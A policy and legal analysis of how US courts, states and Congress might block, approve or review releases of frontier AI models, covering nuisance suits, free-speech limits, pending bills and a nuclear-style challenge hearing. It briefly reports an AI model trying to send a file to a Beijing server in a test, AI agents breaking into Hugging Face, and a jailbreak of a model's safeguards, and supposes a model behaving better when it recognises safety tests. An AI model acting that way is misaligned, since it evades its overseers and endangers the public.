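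Another way is to appoint experts. The 2002 judgment that settled the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft created a committee of three software specialists who could inspect the company's source code. So courts can supervise a large technology company in some detail. But Microsoft had agreed to those terms, and the committee checked how it treated its competitors, which did not require predicting how dangerous a future product might be.

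Florida's September motion would require an independent third party to approve each new model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. This mostly avoids the need to define capability, but the third party would still need a standard for approving models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered one when he told the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. Florida can fairly ask why someone other than OpenAI should not judge the strength of that case. But "an extremely strong case" would need a much more precise definition before a judge could jail anyone for violating the standard.

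### How far a state judge's order reaches

The Florida statute behind the motion allows an injunction that is "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that the order would apply outside Florida. A ban on training in Florida would have very little effect on OpenAI if it trains its models elsewhere.

California's courts are better placed to block a release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state, and a court with authority over a company can generally order it to stop doing something in another state and punish it if it continues. But in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's Unfair Competition Law to overtime that non-residents had worked in other states, even though their employer was Californian. A developer with data centers in Texas would cite that case, and the plaintiffs would answer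 that executives in California decide what to train and when to release it.

The US Constitution also limits how far one state can regulate business in the others. The Supreme Court relaxed this limit somewhat in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, nearly all of which lived outside California. The justices would not strike down a state law merely because it changed what farmers did elsewhere. The law covered only pork sold in California, though. By analogy, an order against offering a new model to Californians would be much safer from a constitutional challenge than an order against training it in Texas. But the safer order would do much less to prevent a catastrophe, and it would do almost nothing about open weights, which someone in California can download minutes after a developer uploads them in Nevada.

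### Binding one company and not its rivals

The Hawaii judge accepted one practical argument from OpenAI, as she did not see how keeping the company out of Hawaii would solve the problems Hunt described when companies with comparable systems could still operate there. She let Hunt amend his complaint, and OpenAI repeated the argument in October 2025, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

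OpenAI has made a similar point against the states. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in, calling its conduct a public nuisance. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single out his company over a challenge every major lab had identified, and called for safety standards for "the entire industry", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). There is some support for his point. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said in October that a model from the Chinese firm Alibaba had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

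Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. If a court stops one developer and the others carry on as before, that chance falls to about 7.8%, so most of the risk remains. The reduction is smaller if the halted company's customers and engineers move to its rivals and speed them up, and the total risk could even rise if the halted company was the most careful of the five.

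Nuisance law has long held each mill that pollutes a river responsible for its own share. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a mill can't defend itself by pointing out that others pollute the river too. The San Francisco plaintiffs have also partly met the objection by suing five developers at once. But their suit doesn't cover other companies, and a California judge has little power over a developer in Hangzhou.

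Industry-wide rules would be better than a series of orders against individual companies, and OpenAI may well be sincere in wanting them. But a defendant gives up nothing by preferring a law that nobody has passed, and that preference doesn't excuse it from obeying existing law.

### What a delay would cost

When a useful product arrives a year late, people lose the benefits it would have provided that year. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the stricter drug approval rules that Congress had passed in 1962 and estimated that patients lost more from drugs being delayed or never released than they gained from avoiding bad ones. Other economists have disputed his figures, but few would deny that people die because of delays. Regulators may give these deaths too little weight because they are harder to notice than deaths caused by a bad drug.

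Some of the most concrete evidence about frontier models comes from cybersecurity. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser, and OpenAI then opened the model to customers of a program called Daybreak Red. Once Firefox's developers fix a flaw, criminals can no longer use it against people who have updated the browser. If attackers can get steadily better models from companies outside the court's reach while defenders have only last November's, a freeze could make everyone's software less safe.

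The 81 flaws support the developers' case less than they seem to, because they show what an existing model can do. If GPT-6 Cyber was finished by 12 November, the nonprofits' order would let OpenAI go on offering it. The loss from a freeze would be the additional flaws that its successor would have found, and nobody knows how many there would be. A model that finds a flaw for Firefox's engineers could also find it for a thief. A judge could reduce the loss by letting vetted defenders use new models while everyone else waits, but that exception would do nothing about dangers that arise before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

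Another objection is that blocking American releases could help China catch up. Hindustan Times reports that the Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale because it fears losing ground to China. If American developers are eight months ahead, a freeze of more than eight months would let Chinese developers draw level, provided they keep up their pace. Both the size of the lead and the pace are uncertain. Some Chinese progress depends on studying and copying American models, so a freeze in California might also slow Chinese developers, though it is unclear by how much.

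The value of a lead in AI depends on which danger is greater. A freeze is plainly risky if the danger is that a hostile government gets powerful AI first, but being first is worth little if nobody can control the systems. The people who want to halt development mostly worry about losing control, while the administration mostly worries about losing to China, which is one reason they fail to address each other's concerns. In either case, a county judge has no good way to assess the balance of power in the Pacific.

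### Whether a model is speech

If releasing a model counts as speech, the First Amendment protects it. The protection is strongest against a "prior restraint", an order that forbids speech before anyone has heard it, such as an injunction. That would make a release harder to block in court than through a licensing law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect a licensing scheme for model releases to survive even if models are speech, because it can include safeguards such as a prompt appeal. They expect much more trouble for a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A catastrophe from AI would be irreparable, but challengers who describe the risk as uncertain will struggle to show that it is immediate.

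Much therefore depends on whether weights are speech at all. Mark and Scher think they probably are not, although the algorithms behind them probably are. This conclusion favors the restrictions on dangerous AI that they support, but there is a sensible case for it. Weights determine what a computer calculates, and hardly anyone reads them to learn what the developer thinks. However, researchers do study weights, and a university group that publishes a model could reasonably say it is sharing a scientific result.

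The main precedents are about ordinary software. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and US export rules required a licence to publish it. A federal judge held in 1996 that the program's source code, the version that programmers write and read, was speech. Two of the three judges on an appeals panel agreed in 1999 but stressed that much software is not expressive. The appeals court then withdrew their opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the case never produced a binding decision.

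*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) may be a better guide. A magazine had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The federal appeals court in New York treated the program as speech but upheld an injunction against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did, not any message in it. Such an order must serve a substantial public interest and not burden much more speech than necessary. A ban on releasing one model with a demonstrated ability to help make a biological weapon could pass this test. A freeze on all more capable models would be less likely to pass, because it would also block models with harmless improvements, such as better French.

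Judges have occasionally blocked the publication of even ordinary prose to prevent a catastrophe. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, because wrongly ruling for the magazine might contribute to nuclear war. The government abandoned the case months later, after a newspaper published much the same information. The judge could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically restricted such information, but plaintiffs suing AI developers have no equivalent statute.

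Whether a model's outputs are protected speech is a separate question. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects what people write with a model's help but gives the model no rights of its own. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide, to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. The parties settled in early 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question. Even if outputs are speech, a ban on releasing a new model leaves people free to say whatever they like with older ones.

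The free-speech argument is probably strongest for open weights, because uploading a file for anyone to read looks a lot like publishing. It is weaker for hosted access, which looks more like selling a service, and weakest for training a model that nobody outside the company will see. This is a problem for anyone worried about catastrophe, because open weights are the only kind of release that nobody can undo.

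### Washington against the states

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress could end many of these lawsuits with a single statute. In June 2026 the White House and members of Congress were discussing a deal that would override some state AI laws in exchange for child-safety legislation, but had no bill text, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). By late November Congress had still not passed any frontier AI law.

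In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing his administration to work with Congress towards a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order also included a way to act against state AI laws without Congress. An executive order tells federal officials what to do and cannot repeal a state's law, so this one told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, as the lawyers Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

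On 24 April 2026 the department joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring, housing and lending. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by pushing developers to discriminate by race and sex, not that federal law displaced it. That argument has no obvious bearing on a nuisance suit over AI agents that break into computers. xAI's claims that Colorado was restricting speech and regulating business in other states would be far more useful to a developer facing a freeze.

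Colorado later repealed the law under pressure from industry and the courts and replaced it with a lighter disclosure rule due in 2027, according to Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026). So the administration got much of what it wanted from Colorado's legislators. This would be harder with public nuisance, because few legislatures would repeal their nuisance law to help an AI company.

The Justice Department has also tried to stop a state from suing at all. In April 2025 it sued Hawaii, one day before the state sued several oil companies over climate change, and argued that Hawaii's case would interfere with American foreign policy. A federal judge dismissed the department's suit because the government had not shown that Hawaii's case would injure it, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026). The judge refused to reconsider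 in July 2026.

A climate case in Colorado offers the developers more hope. *Judge closes Trump admin's case to stop Hawaii climate lawsuit* (Legal Newsline, 2026) reports that state courts have split on whether state law can reach worldwide emissions, and that the US Supreme Court has agreed to decide. The administration warned the justices that if state law can reach them, "every locality in the country could sue essentially anyone in the world". If the Court accepts that argument, AI developers will surely quote it, since their models are also used worldwide. The plaintiffs would have a decent answer, because Congress gave a federal agency power over emissions through the Clean Air Act and has done nothing comparable for frontier AI.

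### The libertarian objection

Libertarians object to prior approval no matter who gives it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects any official with power over releases to come under the largest companies' influence or punish companies that politicians dislike. It considers retaliation especially likely for AI because people use models to produce speech. Its main example is the export control order that made Anthropic switch off Fable and Mythos in June 2026. According to Cato, the government gave its justification verbally and produced no expert report, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the order lifted.

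Much of this criticism applies more strongly to the White House than to a court, because a judge has to publish reasons and let the company answer the evidence, and the company can appeal. Cato dislikes formal processes like the Food and Drug Administration's, but thinks one would be better in these respects than the present informal process. It asks Congress for a statute that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do.

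The worry about politics applies more directly to state attorneys general. Florida's James Uthmeier highlighted his legal actions against technology companies while campaigning for a full term in 2026. An ambitious attorney general can choose which company to sue and cause it a lot of trouble without winning. If he wins an order like the one Florida wants, it will have none of the limits that Cato wants Congress to write into law.

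## The case for a public approval process with a right of review

The Cato Institute and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that disagrees with Cato on most issues, both want Congress to decide when officials may hold back a model. Congress could go further than either proposes and require approval before each release of a frontier model. Under such a law, the government would publish its criteria in advance, an official would explain each decision in writing, and people outside the company could challenge that decision before someone who had not made it.

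A public approval process with a right of review would remove some of the obstacles facing the nonprofits in San Francisco. A challenger would know from the criteria what she had to prove, and she would not have to stretch public nuisance to cover a model that nobody has released. The developer would bear the burden of proof, and the same rules would apply to its competitors.

But a law can include an approval process and a right of review and still leave the public out, because it may give that right only to the company. Most current American proposals have this gap.

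### Who gets the right of review

The Center for American Progress objects mainly to secrecy. The Trump administration cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in July 2026 without published rules, and it has kept secret the framework for frontier models that it reportedly finalized in August. The Center fears that a president could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor in which his family had invested.

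The Center accepts that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict dangerous models. It wants Congress to provide for mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override whenever a president restricts a model, whatever the legal authority.

These conditions protect against officials who wrongly block a model's release, but do much less to stop officials from wrongly allowing one. In the example of the president's family, the company whose model the president held back could sue, but nobody could contest his decision to clear the competitor's model, even if it was more dangerous.

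Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* for giving the public a way to object. Technology companies often promise to serve the public interest, but people disagree about what that requires, so Cohen and Suzor conclude that whoever decides should have to face organized opposition. They doubt that a company can achieve this by polling its users or convening a citizens' assembly, because the company chooses the questions and can ignore the answers. In their view, challengers must be able to organize and get information from sources other than the company, and power must be divided among bodies that check one another.

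The ability to organize matters a lot when people challenge catastrophic risks. A small chance of a pandemic affects everyone, but hardly anyone would spend a year and a lawyer's fees contesting it alone. Most existing appeals against AI decisions are for individuals, such as someone who wants a human to reconsider an automated refusal. Cohen and Suzor also point out that letting more people sue achieves little unless some law limits what AI companies may do. Approval criteria would provide such limits.

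Their example of badly divided power is OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 without a clear explanation and gave way within days to pressure from staff and investors. The board could remove the chief executive, but its structure did not require it to explain why. A statutory duty to give written reasons would fix that problem for approval decisions.

Many of Cohen and Suzor's other examples come from social media, where the stakes are lower and campaigners can try again. Activists seeking changes to platforms' nudity rules won small concessions over years of petitions and protests, whereas people who oppose the release of open weights get only one chance.

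*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes what a challenge procedure needs. Filing should be easy, and deadlines should be short and public. The reviewers must be impartial, and the company must not be able to choose which cases they hear. They need access to the full record, including technical material about the model where the case depends on it. They should answer the challenger's substantial points, explain the result in terms of published rules, and have the power to change it. Abiri also wants a public register of appeals and of any rules that change because of them.

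Abiri mostly considers people appealing decisions that an AI system helped make about them. His rule that silence should not count as a refusal of the appeal is harder to apply when the decision is whether to release a model. Reviewers could block a model by doing nothing if it must stay unreleased until they rule, but a developer may benefit from dragging out the case if the model can be released once the deadline passes. A statute would have to choose a default, and the safer one is probably to hold back open weights but allow hosted access, which the developer can withdraw later.

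Abiri writes about legitimacy, meaning whether people believe that those in power hold it rightfully. He does not claim that a legitimate process makes a model safe. He cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that the mere form of law made people more accepting of even controversial policies such as online censorship. A dignified hearing could likewise make the public comfortable with a dangerous release. The register would allow one check on this, which is to count how often challengers win.

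### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte of California introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would not require approval before release. Its closest equivalent to a permit is registration. Before developing or deploying a frontier model, a large developer would have to file its address, owners and contacts with the Commerce Department and pay a fee, but nobody would assess the model at that point.

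The government would license the examiners instead. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one of these examiners, called an "independent verification organization", which would report at least every six months. The examiners would judge whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

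The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, starting with a provisional order of up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The government would have the burden of proof at the hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. A federal court in Washington, D.C. could set a final order aside if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

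The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. Congressional committees would receive both kinds within three days. Developers would have to publish a report on each new model no later than its release, and the largest developers would also have to publish redacted versions of their examiners' reports.

The bill gives members of the public almost no role. They could confidentially report a safety incident, but an official "may" read their reports and must read those from developers. The reports cover only incidents that have already happened, so they can't be used to challenge a planned release. The bill does not expressly limit who may ask the court in Washington to review an order, and a customer who lost access might try. But if the Secretary never issues an order, a worried resident has very little to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985),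 the US Supreme Court held that judges should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

The bill would give state attorneys general more power. Those who opt in could receive incident and examiners' reports, object to excessive redactions, and sue developers that break the reporting rules. The bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which would probably displace much of California's SB 53. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, such as public nuisance law, so the suits in Florida and California could probably continue.

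The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes these orders as a response to catastrophic incidents, so the power would do little for someone who wants to stop a model before its release.

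Only the company under an order could ask the Secretary to reconsider it. The company would have 48 hours to ask and would have to obey the order in the meantime. According to PolicyRisk, which summarizes pending bills, the Secretary would have five days to answer, and the company could then go to court. Congress would receive a report on every order, naming the company and explaining the decision.

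One of the San Francisco plaintiffs, the Alliance for Secure AI, supports this bill. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes the Alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praising the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question". The Alliance's support for the bill is consistent with its lawsuit, because a power to shut down a malfunctioning system does not stop a company from building the next one.

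Neither bill had become law when Hashim, Irwin and Ford surveyed Congress in late November, after the midterm elections. The House had referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Lieu said in August that Congress had to pass the kill switch bill in 2026, as his office reported in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

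### How a nuclear licence hearing works

American law already lets residents contest the approval of a technology because they fear a catastrophe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the country's reactors, and the Atomic Energy Act entitles anyone "whose interest may be affected" to ask for a hearing. President Trump ordered the commission in 2025 to rewrite its rules and streamline its hearings, so some of the long-standing deadlines below may not last.

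Suppose a company wants to build a reactor ten miles from a woman's house. The commission publishes a notice that it has received the application, and she can read the application except for the protected parts. She then usually has 60 days to file a petition to intervene. The petition has to show that she has a stake in the outcome, and for a new reactor, living within 50 miles is normally enough.

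She must also file at least one "contention", a specific claim that something in the application is wrong or missing. She has to identify the passage she disputes and support her claim with facts or an expert's opinion. The issue must matter to a finding the commission has to make. A bare claim that the reactor could melt down would fail. She would have a good chance if she claimed that the company's flood analysis stops at 1990 and that, by a named hydrologist's calculations, later storms would have gone over the flood wall. She generally cannot use the hearing to argue that the commission's safety rules are too weak.

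The company and the commission's staff have 25 days to answer, and she has seven days to reply. A board of three judges, typically one lawyer and two technical experts, then has about 45 days to decide which contentions to admit for a hearing. If it admits hers, the parties exchange documents and their experts testify. The company has the burden of proof, although she must first produce enough evidence to put the point in doubt. The board issues a written decision, and the loser can ask the commissioners to review it and then go to a federal appeals court.

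The contention rule turns a general fear into a question that experts can answer, but it also requires challengers to have good evidence before they can demand documents from the company. Opponents of nuclear power have complained about this requirement since the commission tightened the rule in 1989. Their complaint is reasonable, because the company knows far more about its reactor than they do.

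### Fitting the hearing into 30 days

Suppose a developer finishes testing a model called Heron on 1 March and wants to release it on 31 March. Under the usual nuclear deadlines, a challenger would wait 137 days just to learn whether she would get a hearing. A law for AI would need deadlines closer to those in the right-hand column.

| Step | Nuclear licence | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice and application | Day 0 | Day 0 |
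| Petition with contentions | Day 60 | Day 7 |
| Answers and reply | Day 92 | Day 11 |
| Ruling on which contentions to hear | Day 137 | Day 13 |
| Hearing and written decision | Often years later | Day 25 |
| Ruling on a first appeal | Months after the decision | Day 30 |

Some contentions would suit this schedule well. Suppose the developer claims that Heron refuses 99% of requests for help with growing dangerous viruses, and a university laboratory finds a way of rephrasing them that works 30 times out of 100. The board's experts could repeat the test in a day. A contention that Heron might escape human control would be harder to frame, but the challenger could argue, for instance, that Heron may have recognized the developer's safety tests as tests and behaved better than it would in ordinary use. A contention that nobody should build such models would fail, as an attack on nuclear power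 in general fails today.

Seven days is very little time to find such flaws. A reactor application may be public for months before the deadline, but AI developers often publish a system card on the day of release. The FRONTIER Act would still allow this. On day 0, Heron's developer would have to publish its system card and safety case and let qualified outsiders start testing the model. Otherwise only people who already had access could write an admissible contention.

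The developer may also change the model during the case. If it blocks the laboratory's rephrasing on day 15, the board would have to decide whether the contention still stands. The laboratory would want another week to look for new rephrasings, which would delay the release. But if the board dismisses the contention at once, a developer can win every case by fixing only the example presented. The board could instead assess whether the developer's method of finding such flaws is good enough, though that would take longer.

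Heron's judges would also lack the detailed engineering standards that the nuclear commission has built up over decades. They could borrow the FRONTIER Act's test, that expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk, but they would struggle to apply it. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is 100 expected deaths, which the benefits of a useful medical model might outweigh. A 1 in 100 chance is 10,000 expected deaths. Experts might disagree about Heron's risk by more than this factor of 100, and there are no past cases to settle the disagreement.

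The number of hearings is another problem, because a developer may release several models a year and update them constantly. Congress could reserve full hearings for models that cross a set threshold of dangerous capability and for any open-weight release of a frontier model. It could also allow a limited hosted preview during the 30 days. But the developer's own staff might have been using Heron for weeks before the notice, so a law meant to address loss of control would also need an earlier hearing on internal use.

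### Delay, secrecy and money

The usual objection to hearings is that they take too long, as many have in nuclear licensing. In 2007 the energy company Entergy applied to run its two Indian Point reactors near New York City for another 20 years. New York State and others contested the application, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission renewed the licences only in 2018, after Entergy had agreed to close the plant early. The reactors kept running throughout, because an old licence stays in force while the commission considers a timely renewal application. A new AI model would have no old licence to keep it in use, and it would be obsolete long before such a case ended.

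But a nuclear hearing often has to wait for the commission's staff to finish long technical studies. The FRONTIER Act is a better guide to what is possible for AI. It would give a developer a hearing and a decision within 30 days on whether its model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If 30 days is enough to decide a developer's objection, the public's objections probably don't need to take years. The comparison is slightly unfair because outsiders have to learn about a model the developer already knows, but giving them earlier access would narrow that gap. Firm deadlines and a prompt appeal would also help the law survive a First Amendment challenge.

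A hearing on whether Heron can help make a virus might reveal how to make one. The nuclear commission has a similar problem with plans for protecting reactors from attack. A challenger can ask for protected documents within ten days of the notice and must show that she probably has a stake and needs them for her case. She may have to promise confidentiality and, for the most sensitive security information, pass a background check. The board can close part of the hearing.

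Requests to withhold trade secrets deserve more suspicion than requests to withhold virus recipes. Cohen and Suzor warn against readily accepting companies' claims of commercial secrecy, and a board could read the disputed material before deciding what to withhold. Even so, most people would see the decision on Heron but not the most important evidence. They would have to trust the experts who saw it, and many people who understand frontier models well have worked for the companies that make them.

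Money is a harder problem, because a challenger needs experts before she can file a contention, and Congress has long barred the nuclear commission from paying challengers' costs. Small groups sometimes win. In the 1990s Citizens Against Nuclear Trash, a group of Louisiana residents, fought a proposed uranium enrichment plant for years. A licensing board refused the licence in 1997, and the company gave up in 1998 after the commissioners had partly reversed the board's decision. Few groups could match the residents' effort within 30 days.

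A better approach is California's, where the utility regulator can order a utility to pay the reasonable costs of a customer group that contributes substantially to a decision, even if the group does not get everything it asked for. An AI law could fund similar payments with fees from developers. Because payment comes afterwards, a small group would still need some money in advance to hire its first expert.

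Heron's richest opponents might be rival developers, who would profit from delay. Cohen and Suzor suggest objective criteria for taking part, to keep out people who act in bad faith. Congress could bar competitors from filing, but a competitor could pay a nonprofit to file instead. Challengers should therefore have to disclose who funds them, and the board should reject weak contentions quickly, whoever files them.

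## Whether the United States has an approval that can be challenged

Unlike Heron's release, real releases in the United States don't come with a written decision that opponents could challenge. But in the summer of 2026, federal officials forced one company's models offline and held back another's. A court could review some of these actions, though mostly at the request of people who wanted the models released.

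### A review without a licence

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is mainly about computer security. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of how good models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier plan included a mandatory 90-day review, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*.

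Two sentences in the order, as printed in the Federal Register, weaken a challenger's position. One disclaims authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The other, which is standard in executive orders, provides that the order creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. Even if the NSA never tested any models, a resident could not use the order to make it test them.

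The tests would also miss much of what she worries about. A model that could help someone make a virus but was mediocre at hacking might never qualify for review. Developers can also decline to take part, so the review may have gaps even for hacking, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

### How Commerce took Fable and Mythos offline

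On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This one required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

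The two sides disagree about why, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could turn the model into a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when it refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that turned up a few minor, already known flaws. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

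On 26 June Commerce let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic had added new safeguards, which Commerce's AI laboratory tested. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, Anthropic had also agreed to coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use.

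This is the closest the United States has come to approving the release of a frontier model. The letter made it illegal to offer the models to foreigners without a licence, and officials lifted that restriction after negotiating conditions. But the models were already on sale when the letter arrived, so Commerce was allowing their return rather than approving their first release.

### OpenAI's green light

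OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Sam Altman wrote that day that the company was starting with a limited preview instead, at the government's request. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

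No Commerce letter to OpenAI is publicly known. The Center for American Progress thinks the company didn't need one because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is a plausible guess, but a company might also agree to a two-week delay because it wants government contracts or shares the officials' worry about hackers.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework for these reviews on 1 August and has kept it secret. The White House had previewed it for selected companies but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, according to The Next Web. More than 25 organizations asked for it to be published. They included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs in San Francisco.

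Officials could publish the rules for reviewing models without publishing the tests. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a hostile government could learn from them what American officials don't check. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives the example of encryption. For decades, export rules specified which key lengths the government controlled, while its methods for assessing the products stayed classified. She wants officials to publish similar rules stating what brings a model under review, when the 30 days begin, and what happens when they end. The GPT-5.6 episode did not settle these questions. When she wrote in August, about 100 organizations had early access to models, and officials had published no criteria for choosing the organizations.

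Later announcements have not created a formal approval either. The White House accord of September carries no sanctions. In October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", but the appointment does not by itself give that body legal power over releases. A president can't create that power without a basis in the Constitution or a statute.

### Final agency action

The main law for challenging federal agencies is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It lets people harmed by an agency's action ask a court to set the action aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Unless another statute says otherwise, the action has to be "final". In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the US Supreme Court said that for an action to be final, the agency must have finished deciding, and the decision must determine someone's rights or obligations or have other legal consequences.

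The letter to Anthropic seems to meet both conditions. Commerce had made its decision, and according to the lawsuit described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar threat in *Sackett v. EPA* (2012). The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered an Idaho couple to restore a building plot that it considered a protected wetland or face heavy daily fines. The Court let them sue at once rather than wait for the agency to sue them.

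The government's consent to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is much harder to fit into this test. If the review was voluntary, OpenAI could have released the model to everyone on 26 June without breaking the executive order. In that case, the government had only expressed a preference that OpenAI wait, and its consent on 8 July withdrew that preference without removing any publicly known legal obstacle.

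Judges don't always accept an agency's label, though. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the EPA called a document guidance, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reviewed it because officials treated it as binding. A challenger could make the same argument about the August framework if officials use it to decide who may launch, but she would first need to know what it contains.

She would also need to know who made the decision. The Administrative Procedure Act covers agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president isn't one. Nor is a White House office that only advises him. An office with substantial authority of its own can count. In *Soucie v. David* (1971), the appeals court in Washington held that the White House's Office of Science and Technology was an agency because it evaluated federal research programs as well as giving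 advice. (The case arose under the Freedom of Information Act, but courts have used the same approach for both laws.)

Executive Order 14409 gives the formal tasks to ordinary agencies, so the NSA's designation of a covered model is an agency decision. The designation doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model, however. It is less clear whether an agency made the GPT-5.6 decision, because reports attribute it to "the Trump administration". If the president made it himself, the Act doesn't apply.

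### The exemption for export controls

The Anthropic letter was the clearest decision officials made that summer, but courts can't review it in the usual way. *Administrative procedure* (U.S. Code, 2024), a section of the export-control statute, exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part on judicial review. It also frees Commerce from having to publish a proposed rule and invite comments.

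Challengers can still bring constitutional claims. They can also argue that officials acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave them, which lawyers call an *ultra vires* claim. *Ultra vires* claims seldom succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared them to a Hail Mary pass, the desperate long throw at the end of a football game. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on an export blacklist over alleged forced labor argued that the export-control statute did not allow blacklisting over human rights. The appeals court in Washington refused an injunction because the company had not shown that Commerce was violating a clear command in the statute.

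Anthropic's customers might have had a better chance than most challengers. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Commerce also had to treat using a model as receiving an export, although a person who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that using software remotely was not an export.

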